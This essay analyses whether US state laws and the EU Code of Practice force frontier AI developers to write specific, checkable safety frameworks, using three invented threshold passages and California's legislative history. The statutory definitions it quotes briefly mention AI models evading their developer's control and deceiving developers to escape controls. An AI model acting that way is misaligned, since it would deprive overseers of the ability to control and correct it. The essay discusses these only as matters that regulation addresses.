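# Legal content requirements for frontier AI safety frameworks: do they prevent vagueness?

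## Safety frameworks and the laws that now prescribe their contents

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack with nobody directing it. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily and decided what to put in them. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lists the topics a large developer's framework must cover, and the European Union has a code of practice that does much the same for the companies that sign it. Such rules can make a developer write about a topic, but it is much less clear whether they can make it write anything specific, and who could send back a framework that is too vague.

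### The usual parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The documents have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most share five parts. The risk of biological weapons can illustrate each part.

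The first part is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises further assessment or protection. OpenAI's framework has a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice (anyone with basic technical training in the area) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

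Model evaluations test whether a model has reached or is close to a threshold. Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices with a task, and with a public set of biology questions. Frameworks often call for testing before deployment, during training, or at intervals after release. Seven of the twelve frameworks also include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless.

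Safety mitigations are measures that keep people from using a dangerous ability once the model has it. A developer might train the model to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious, and add a filter to block harmful answers the model still gives.

Those measures are of little use if someone steals the model. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train the refusals away. Frameworks therefore describe how the developer secures the weights. The developer might let only a few named employees reach the files and keep a log of every access. METR found a commitment to secure the weights in eleven of the twelve documents.

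Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to serious harm. OpenAI bases its thresholds on these models. Nine of the twelve frameworks also include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### From voluntary documents to legal duties

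The first company policy appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. A year and a half after Seoul, METR counted twelve published frameworks, which left eight of the twenty companies without one. Publishing little or nothing broke a company's commitment, but it was not illegal.

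California's legislature tried to change this in 2024 with SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required yearly audits by outside assessors, a way to shut a model down completely, and safety protocols before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, which led to an expert working group. In 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, without the audits or the shutdown rule. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models.

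New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version would have prohibited the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill itself would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, removed the ban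 on deployment, and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third of these laws, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the other two, with the notable addition that an independent third party must audit each large developer's compliance every year.

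The EU took a different route. Its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) to show that they comply with those duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that a company may prove its compliance by other suitable means. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework", the Code's name for a safety framework. The state laws call theirs a "frontier AI framework".

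### Who must have a framework, and from when

| Instrument | Status | Who must have a framework | Framework duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, together with audits |
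| EU Code, under the AI Act | Voluntary code; the Act's duties apply since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025; for models already released by then, 2 August 2027 |

The three states use the same test for coverage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

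Because the tests match, the laws cover the same companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois law too, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. Coverage does not depend on where a company is headquartered. New York's law, for instance, applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

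The Illinois Act takes effect a year before its framework duty does. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state, listing its owners and contact persons. The framework and the first audit follow in 2028. In practice, the gap matters little to a company that already has a framework for California, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments.

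New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office in charge, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

Companies must meet the EU AI Act's duties for any general-purpose model released from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model, or order a recall.

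Federal action could still weaken all three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the past year's attempts to override state AI laws: an executive order in December 2025, a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, but a bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what the three laws do. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a softer version that would leave more protective state laws in force.

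### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

A framework under the state laws has to deal with "catastrophic risk", and the three states define the term in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm from a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

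- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the specified amount of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is clear on this, though some summaries present the two as alternatives. An AI agent that broke into a bank's systems unsupervised and destroyed $2 billion of property would qualify. A propaganda campaign written with a model's help would normally not qualify, however far it spread, because persuasion is not on the list. Google DeepMind's voluntary framework goes further than the state definition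 on this point by covering harmful manipulation.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property in New York or in the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

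The AI Act's term, "systemic risk", is broader and less precise. It means a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of monetary damage. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no minimum revenue. The Code is somewhat more specific, naming four risks that every signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber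 offence; and harmful manipulation. All but harmful manipulation have close counterparts in the state definition.

### The problem that legislators named

New York's legislators gave their reasons in findings at the head of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Findings explain a law but place no duty on anyone. The legislators accepted that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but objected that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure the transparency and protection that the public needs. They proposed "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" as the remedy. California's legislature had adopted nearly the same finding a few months earlier, with "reporting" where New York has "information".

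Consistency and sufficiency are separate complaints, and the first is easier to support with evidence. The findings name no company and give no examples, but METR's comparison provides some. Three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds. Among the others, Microsoft sorted its models into four risk levels using verbal descriptions, xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, gave "illustrative" levels and promised detailed evaluations later. An outsider would struggle to compare these companies. Sufficiency is harder to assess by counting, because a tally of the topics in a document doesn't measure how much information the document contains about them.

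The state laws also require a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so its wording has legal consequences. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer that fails to comply can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk before release, it breaks the law the first time it skips the test. If it writes instead that it will involve outside experts where appropriate, it is hard to think of anything it could do that would clearly breach that commitment. xAI's framework used similar phrasing before the laws took effect, setting out thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". On its own, the duty to comply gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, so much depends on how much the law requires the framework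 to contain.

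## What makes a framework vague, and how a content requirement might prevent it

A framework can be vague because it skips a topic, covers it in terms that nobody can measure, or sets a clear threshold without committing the developer to do anything when a model crosses it. A law that fixes one of these faults may not fix the others. The three invented passages below could each serve as the threshold for biological weapons in a developer's framework.

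- Passage A: "We take biological misuse seriously and will consider serious risks before we release a model."
- Passage B: "If a model gives significant help to novices who want to make a biological weapon, we will apply appropriate safeguards."
- Passage C: "Before release, an outside laboratory will give 100 people with basic biology training a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a known pathogen. About 10% of such people succeed without the model. If 40% or more succeed with it, we will not release the model until added safeguards bring the figure below 20% in a repeat test. We will publish all results within 30 days."

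### Five properties of a specific commitment

Coverage is the easiest property to check, because a framework either addresses a topic or leaves it out. All three passages cover biological weapons. So does the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which has wording close to passage A. METR quotes it as setting the biological threshold at the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". Those words might apply to any model that can explain a microbiology textbook. Elsewhere, the framework describes the threat more precisely, as a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon.

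A term is measurable if two people with the same test results would have to agree on whether a model meets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found that most set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful. Developers can also remove a measure they once had. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks and gives the example of Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as its example of a substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 dropped both the multiple and the years, and referred only to "historical rates".

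Biological risk is hard to measure because nobody can ethically test whether novices succeed in making a weapon. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, therefore relies on comparison with other models. It names three models whose developers had already taken precautions against biological misuse, and presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached the threshold, unless later evidence such as a laboratory trial shows otherwise. The template defines the cyberattack threshold more directly. A model reaches it when it can solve challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate.

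Even a measurable threshold is of little use unless the framework states what the developer will do when a model crosses it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky formalised this structure as "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have specified protections in place. Either half can be vague, so Stelling and colleagues look for two measures, one for the danger and one for the protection. For example, a developer might promise that once a model reaches the danger level, fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its refusals will succeed.

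The choice of verb also affects how vague a commitment is. Zhu ranks commitments from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. Google DeepMind weakened a commitment in this way when it changed its promise that its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

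Outsiders can check a commitment only if they can see some evidence of whether it was kept. Even a measurable threshold can't be checked from outside if the developer runs the test in private and never reports the result. Stelling and colleagues describe a case where outsiders could check. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, which would normally contain them, and anyone could see that the card was missing. Naming a responsible body also helps. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils, so an outsider could at least ask whether they had met, whereas version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits as reasons why outside assessments of compliance remain limited.

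Finally, a developer can justify its choice or announce it without giving a reason. METR's template leaves radiological weapons out of its threshold on the ground that they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons on the ground that the materials are so hard to get. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also excludes radiological and nuclear risks, but because it considers research into their likelihood immature. Readers can dispute either developer's reasons once they are stated. Justifying a number takes more work, because the developer would have to state the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept and then show why its threshold and safeguards keep the risk below that level.

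| Property | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the topic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses measurable terms | No | No | Yes |
| Ties a stated result to a stated action | No | Only loosely | Yes |
| Lets an outsider check compliance | No | Hardly | Yes, from the published results |
| Justifies the choice | No | No | No |

### What a result of 35% would require

Suppose that a developer runs the trial on a new model and 35% of the novices succeed, against 10% without it.

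Under passage A, the developer has to consider the result. One meeting would meet that requirement, and the developer could release the model the same day.

Under passage B, whether the developer must add safeguards depends on whether a 35% success rate shows "significant help". A critic would point out that the model more than tripled the success rate. The developer could reply that almost two in three novices still failed at a single step, and that making a weapon takes many steps. Nothing in the passage settles the argument. Even if the developer conceded, it would only have to apply "appropriate safeguards", which might be a strong new filter or an extra line in the terms of use.

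Under passage C, the developer must publish the result and may then release the model without added safeguards, because 35% is below 40%. If the result had been 45%, passage C would have prohibited the release, but the duties under A and B would have been just as uncertain.

Passage C also has gaps. In a trial with 100 people, a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 45% (the 95% confidence interval), so the true rate might be above the 40% limit. If the passage applied the limit to the top of that range, the same trial would block the release. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins in thresholds for a related reason, that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Passage C also doesn't specify whether the novices used the model with its refusals switched off, which could easily change the result by more than five points.

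### Specific does not mean strict

A passage can be precise without being strict. Passage C is the most precise of the three, but it requires no protection for a model that scores 35%, while passage B, on a critic's reading, requires some. Changing passage C's limit would not make it any less precise, but a limit of 30% would have stopped the release, and hardly any model would ever trigger a limit of 90%. METR similarly warns that the safeguards listed in its own template may not be sufficient for the thresholds they accompany.

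Conversely, a company that publishes passage A might run careful trials in private and hold back any model that raises the success rate above 15%. Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer with strong internal practices could score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They defend scoring the text anyway because they think developers should document these practices publicly.

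A precise but lax threshold is still useful because it exposes the developer's choice to criticism. Biologists can argue that 40% is too high, and journalists can notice if the developer raises it to 60% a year later. Passage A gives them no figure to dispute, and the developer can relax its real standard without changing the text.

### Grading as a method

Several groups have designed ways to grade frameworks on these qualities. Stelling and colleagues mention two earlier papers that proposed criteria without applying them. One of those papers has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" leave it unclear what a developer would have to do to meet them. Their scheme has 65 narrower criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, which could be a number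 of deaths for biological weapons or a description of a scenario.

Scores run from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for moderate detail. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores. Nobody has graded the invented passages, but under these rules passage A would probably score about 10%, passage B 25% or 50%, and passage C at least 75% on the criteria for thresholds. Raising the limit in passage C to 90% should leave its grade unchanged, because the criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether its numbers are well chosen.

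Zhu's scheme is instead meant to track individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next, but it separates much the same properties. It sorts commitments about evaluation into scope, trigger and threshold, method, third parties, disclosure, and consequence. Scope corresponds to coverage, and third parties and disclosure correspond to what an outsider can check. The scheme has no category for justification, while Stelling and colleagues have several criteria for it.

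A company's ranking can depend on what the grader counts as evidence. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of the frameworks and placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other safety work, put Google DeepMind well ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also looks beyond frameworks, which are only one of the six areas it grades. Grading the text alone is the closer model for a legal requirement about a document's contents.

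### The argument for a legal floor

A grade has no legal force. The argument that a law could do better, by setting a minimum level of detail, needs five premises:

1. The law names the topic.
2. Its wording demands more than a mention.
3. Someone compares the framework with that wording.
4. That reader can compel a rewrite.
5. Being found insufficient costs the developer more than being specific.

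If all five are true, a developer that would rather publish passage A has a legal reason to write something closer to passage C. If any is false, the law gives it little reason to do so, though concern for its reputation still might. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment.

A content requirement applies only to the topics the law names, which anyone can check by reading it. A law might, for example, require thresholds but omit what the developer must do when a model crosses one. Developers could then comply by stating only the "if" half of an if-then commitment.

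Passage A can be used to test a law's wording. If a developer could publish it and truthfully claim to have complied, the law requires only that the framework mention the topic. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds, and a lawyer could argue that passage A describes an approach, though a thin one. The EU Code requires risk tiers that "are measurable", and passage A doesn't meet that requirement on any reading. Passage B would be harder to judge.

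Someone must have the job of comparing a framework with the law. The premise is false if an agency merely receives and files the documents, or if competent readers keep reaching opposite conclusions about the same text, because a developer could then contest any finding. There is some evidence that written rules can help readers agree. Zhu had a language model code 710 commitments three times, and the runs agreed almost completely on whether a commitment had changed in substance (0.92 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But all the runs used one model and one author's rules, with no independent human coder, and opposing lawyers would have far more reason to disagree.

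The power to make a developer rewrite its framework is different from the power to punish it for breaking its promises. An auditor who checks only adherence, meaning whether a developer does what its framework promises, would have to pass a company that published passage A and then held the meeting it promised. The premise that a regulator can compel a rewrite would be false if a regulator called a framework insufficient and could do nothing when the developer left it unchanged.

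The premise about cost is the most open to doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a regulator rejects a vague framework, *R* the cost of rejection to the developer, and *S* the cost of being specific. A developer that cares only about cost will be specific when *p* × *R* is greater than *S*. Suppose that *p* is 20% and *R* is $1 million. Vagueness then has an expected cost of $200,000. If passage C brings a 5% chance of a delay that would cost $100 million, *S* is $5 million and the developer stays vague. With the same *p*, rejection would have to cost more than $25 million for the developer to be specific. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a regulator that can delay a release, or keep rejecting drafts until one is good enough, might have more influence than one that can only impose a modest fine.

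Being specific has practical disadvantages for developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, no longer had them. This sequence doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but if it had kept them, a model already on the market would have exceeded the company's own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues consider exposure to liability part of a framework's purpose. They also accept that flexible wording may suit a document meant mainly to help a company learn, since a test that looks sound today may turn out to be poor. This is one reason people disagree about how much detail a law should fix in advance. The premise that a finding of insufficiency would be worse for developers than being specific would be false if they accepted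 such findings, paid any penalties and kept publishing vague frameworks.

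## California's ten required topics

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The invented sentences below show about the least a developer could write on each topic and still claim to have addressed it. They assume the reading of the law most favourable to the developer, which a court might reject.

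| Topic (paragraph) | A minimal answer |
|---|---|
| Thresholds (2) | "For each new model, our safety team decides what level of ability would cause concern and tests whether the model has reached it." |
| Mitigations (3) | "If a test reveals a serious risk, we add safeguards in proportion to it." |
| Review before deployment (4) | "Senior staff review the test results and safeguards before we release a model or use it widely within the company." |
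| Internal use (10) | "We run the same tests on models that we use internally, and watch for attempts to evade our controls." |
| Standards (1) | "We follow the development of national and international standards and industry best practices, and adopt those that suit our models." |
| Third parties (5) | "We consider outside assessment case by case." |
| Security of weights (7) | "We restrict employees' access to unreleased weights and protect them against outside intruders." |
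| Incidents (8) | "Employees report suspected incidents to our security team, which investigates and responds." |
| Governance (9) | "Our head of safety makes sure that staff follow this framework." |
| Updates (6) | "We review this framework every year and treat a model as substantially modified when our safety team believes its risks have changed." |

Together, the ten answers come to about 160 words.

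### Where the wording requires more than a mention

The first four topics in the table deal with how a developer finds and handles dangerous abilities. The threshold paragraph refers to "defining and assessing thresholds", so a developer giving the minimal answer would describe a process without disclosing a threshold. The Act permits "multiple-tiered thresholds" but doesn't require more than one level, and it doesn't mention numbers.

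The paragraph on mitigations is a little more demanding. Developers must describe mitigations "based on the results of assessments" against their thresholds, so a list of safeguards with no link to any test would fall short. This is the closest the list comes to an if-then commitment. However, a developer doesn't have to state which result leads to which safeguard, and the paragraph on deployment doesn't require it to name a result that would stop a release. For internal use, a developer must address the specific danger that a model might get round the company's oversight.

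The two topics that involve sources outside the company, standards and third parties, are the easiest to satisfy with a single sentence. The Act doesn't name a standard that developers must use. It also doesn't specify who counts as a third party, how much access an assessor should have, or when the assessment should take place.

The remaining topics concern the running of the company. An answer on security must cover both employees and outsiders, and both theft of the weights and tampering with them, but only for weights that the developer hasn't released. The paragraph on incidents uses a defined term. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things, according to the enacted text in AGORA:

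- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer could give the minimal answer without explaining how it would detect any of these. It must also describe "any criteria" that trigger a revision of its framework, wording that allows it to have none. But it must explain how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, the public document that accompanies each release.

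### Two readings of "approaches"

On a narrow reading of the Act, a developer that writes "We do not use third parties" has stated its approach to using third parties and has therefore complied. Another part of the same section supports this reading, because it requires transparency reports to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and that extent could be zero.

A developer could also write that it has no numerical threshold, since the Act doesn't require one. It would be in a weaker position if it had no thresholds at all, as was true of three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. It could argue that the Act only refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so a company that uses none has nothing to describe. But the Act's paragraph on mitigations relies on the results of threshold assessments, which wouldn't exist without thresholds.

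On a broader reading, "approaches" leaves the choice of method to the developer, who must then describe the method it has chosen. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol is normally a procedure someone can follow, and "we consider outside assessment case by case" hardly describes one. Developers must also "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, which makes little sense if a framework contains nothing a developer could fail to do. The legislature's findings, which a court can use to interpret an ambiguous word, also support this reading. In them, the legislature states an intent "to create more transparency" and calls for reporting that is "standardized, and objective".

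Some commentators read the Act in this broader way. Future of Privacy Forum says the framework must document governance structures, mitigation processes and cybersecurity practices. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a user named tlevin wrote that the law "probably" requires companies to publish sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk, but that this would depend on how the state implements it.

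Even the broader reading doesn't settle how much detail is enough. For example, "Two members of our safety team review the biology test results before each release" is a protocol that the developer could follow or break, but it reveals almost nothing about what the reviewers would consider dangerous.

### The standard of detail that the legislature dropped

An earlier version of SB 53, as amended on 8 July 2025, did set a standard of detail, requiring a "safety and security protocol" that "describes in specific detail" each of its topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces that text and further amendments that Senator Wiener had accepted. The amended draft was stricter than the enacted law in several ways.

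| Subject | July 2025 draft, with the committee's amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of detail | "Describes in specific detail" | "Describes how the large frontier developer approaches" |
| Thresholds | The thresholds, how the developer will assess whether a model has reached them, and what it will do at each one | How it approaches defining and assessing thresholds |
| Third parties | The extent to which, and how, it will use them | How it approaches using them |
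| Repeatable results | How far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No requirement |
| Incidents | Procedures, whom it will notify and when, and whether it can promptly shut the model down | How it approaches identifying and responding to them |
| Check on clarity | A yearly independent audit from 2030 | No requirement |

The committee wanted thresholds in the protocol because outside experts could then test models against them and verify what developers reported. Experts can't do this if the protocol only describes how a company approaches defining thresholds.

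The auditor would have had to check whether the developer followed its protocol and report any part that wasn't "stated clearly enough" to show whether it had complied. Passage A, which promises only to "consider serious risks" before a release, would have been an obvious candidate to report as too vague. The auditor couldn't have ordered a rewrite, but would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary of the audit.

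The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that the required disclosures were "far too specific" and wanted the law to allow "a level of generality". In a letter that the committee reproduced, they argued that a developer might have to keep using a safeguard because its protocol named it, even after finding a better one. They also argued that detailed descriptions of security would help attackers, just as a bank would help robbers by posting its camera positions, guard routines and vault-emptying times online.

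The security concern is strongest for the protection of weights and much weaker for thresholds, since someone who wants to steal a model learns little from the test score at which its developer would add safeguards. The draft also let developers redact details to protect cybersecurity. A developer could have changed its protocol at any time to replace outdated safeguards, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

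The version of 5 September dropped the standard of detail and added an explicit duty to "comply with" the framework. A second analysis by the committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including by removing audits and "simplifying disclosure requirements". It doesn't mention the words "in specific detail", but the trade groups later sent a letter thanking legislators for changing "the level of detail required" of the framework, which California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) quotes for the Assembly's floor debate. They still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

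This history favours the narrow reading, because a court may infer that legislators who deleted a requirement for specific detail no longer wanted it. The committee's summary of the bill changed similarly. In July the committee wrote that the bill set no particular standards "for these plans", and in September that it set none "for these disclosures". By this account, the July bill let developers choose their plans but regulated how fully they described them, while the September bill left both to the developers.

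But the legislative history doesn't show that a bare mention is enough. In July, when the text still required specific detail, Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, was already describing the bill as requiring transparency about "the approaches they are using". The word "approaches" may therefore refer to a company's freedom to choose its methods. In its September analysis, the committee also expected the framework to include "the capability thresholds the developer will use", which is more than the text expressly requires.

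The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes an even stricter law that requires developers to disclose their thresholds and document the steps they take when a model exceeds one. This is weak evidence because parts of the document are out of date. For instance, it still includes a statement from Senator Wiener's office about the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage, a power that the September amendments had removed.

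Supporters didn't expect the law to require much more than companies were already doing. Secure AI Project called the requirements "minimal" compared with existing voluntary practice, and Anthropic wrote that they would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Those practices included publishing frameworks with thresholds such as "meaningful uplift". Given how supporters presented the law, it probably didn't make such wording illegal. The most plausible interpretation is that a developer must describe some real procedure for each topic, but can decide how precisely to do so.

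### How the three passages would fare

Passage B promises "appropriate safeguards" if a model gives "significant help" to novices, while passage C sets out a trial with 100 people and a limit of 40%. The table shows how the paragraphs on thresholds and mitigations apply to all three passages.

| Passage | Narrow reading | Broader reading | July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arguably passes | Fails | Fails |
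| B | Passes | Passes if the framework also describes a test for "significant help" | Fails |
| C | Passes | Passes | Passes, with a statement on whether outsiders could reproduce the trial |

The developer that wrote passage A would have to argue that "serious risks" is a threshold and that considering them is an assessment. It could strengthen its case by adding the minimal answers on thresholds and mitigations from the first table, but outsiders would learn hardly anything more.

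Passage B includes a level of ability and a response, but no way to find out whether a model has reached that level. Adding a sentence such as "We use sets of biology questions and expert judgement to decide this" would fill the gap. The passage would then probably satisfy the broader reading too, although "significant" and "appropriate" would still be vague. The July draft would have required the developer to describe in specific detail what it would do at each threshold, and "appropriate safeguards" lacks that detail.

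Passage C also helps satisfy the paragraph on third parties, because an outside laboratory runs the trial. But even passage C covers only biological weapons. A developer would also need to describe how it assesses the other catastrophic risks in the Act's definition.

The enacted wording might therefore stop a developer from publishing passage A, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer passage C to a slightly longer passage B.

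### Reviews, reasons for changes and transparency reports

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer can conclude that no update is needed, and doesn't have to publish anything about the review.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This could expose the kind of quiet weakening that Zhu found in voluntary frameworks. When Google DeepMind removed the doubling of research progress from its threshold, for example, a rule like this would have required it to give a public reason if the change was material. The Act's definitions don't explain what "material" means. The rule also favours developers that start out vague. A company that replaces passage C with passage A would almost certainly have to explain why, but one that has only ever published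 passage A would never have to justify the missing number.

Transparency reports can provide facts that the framework leaves out. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, third parties' involvement and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company with passage B in its framework might have to disclose that it ran a trial in which 35% of novices succeeded. But it might instead summarise the trial as "our tests found no significant help to novices", and the Act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. The duty covers only assessments conducted under the framework, so a developer whose framework promises few assessments may have little to summarise.

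The July draft would have required developers to disclose much more: the results themselves, why the evidence supported them, the reasons for releasing the model, and the limitations of the assessments. It would also have required them to disclose how much access outside assessors had before release and any limits on what those assessors could tell the public. The enacted rules are close to what the trade groups requested in their July letter, where they asked the legislature to require only a "high-level summary" of evaluations and of any third-party assessments, and to let companies rely on their existing model cards.

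The enacted law also makes assessments of internal use less public. The July draft would have required developers to publish them, whereas the enacted law requires developers to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Misleading statements and redactions

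The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

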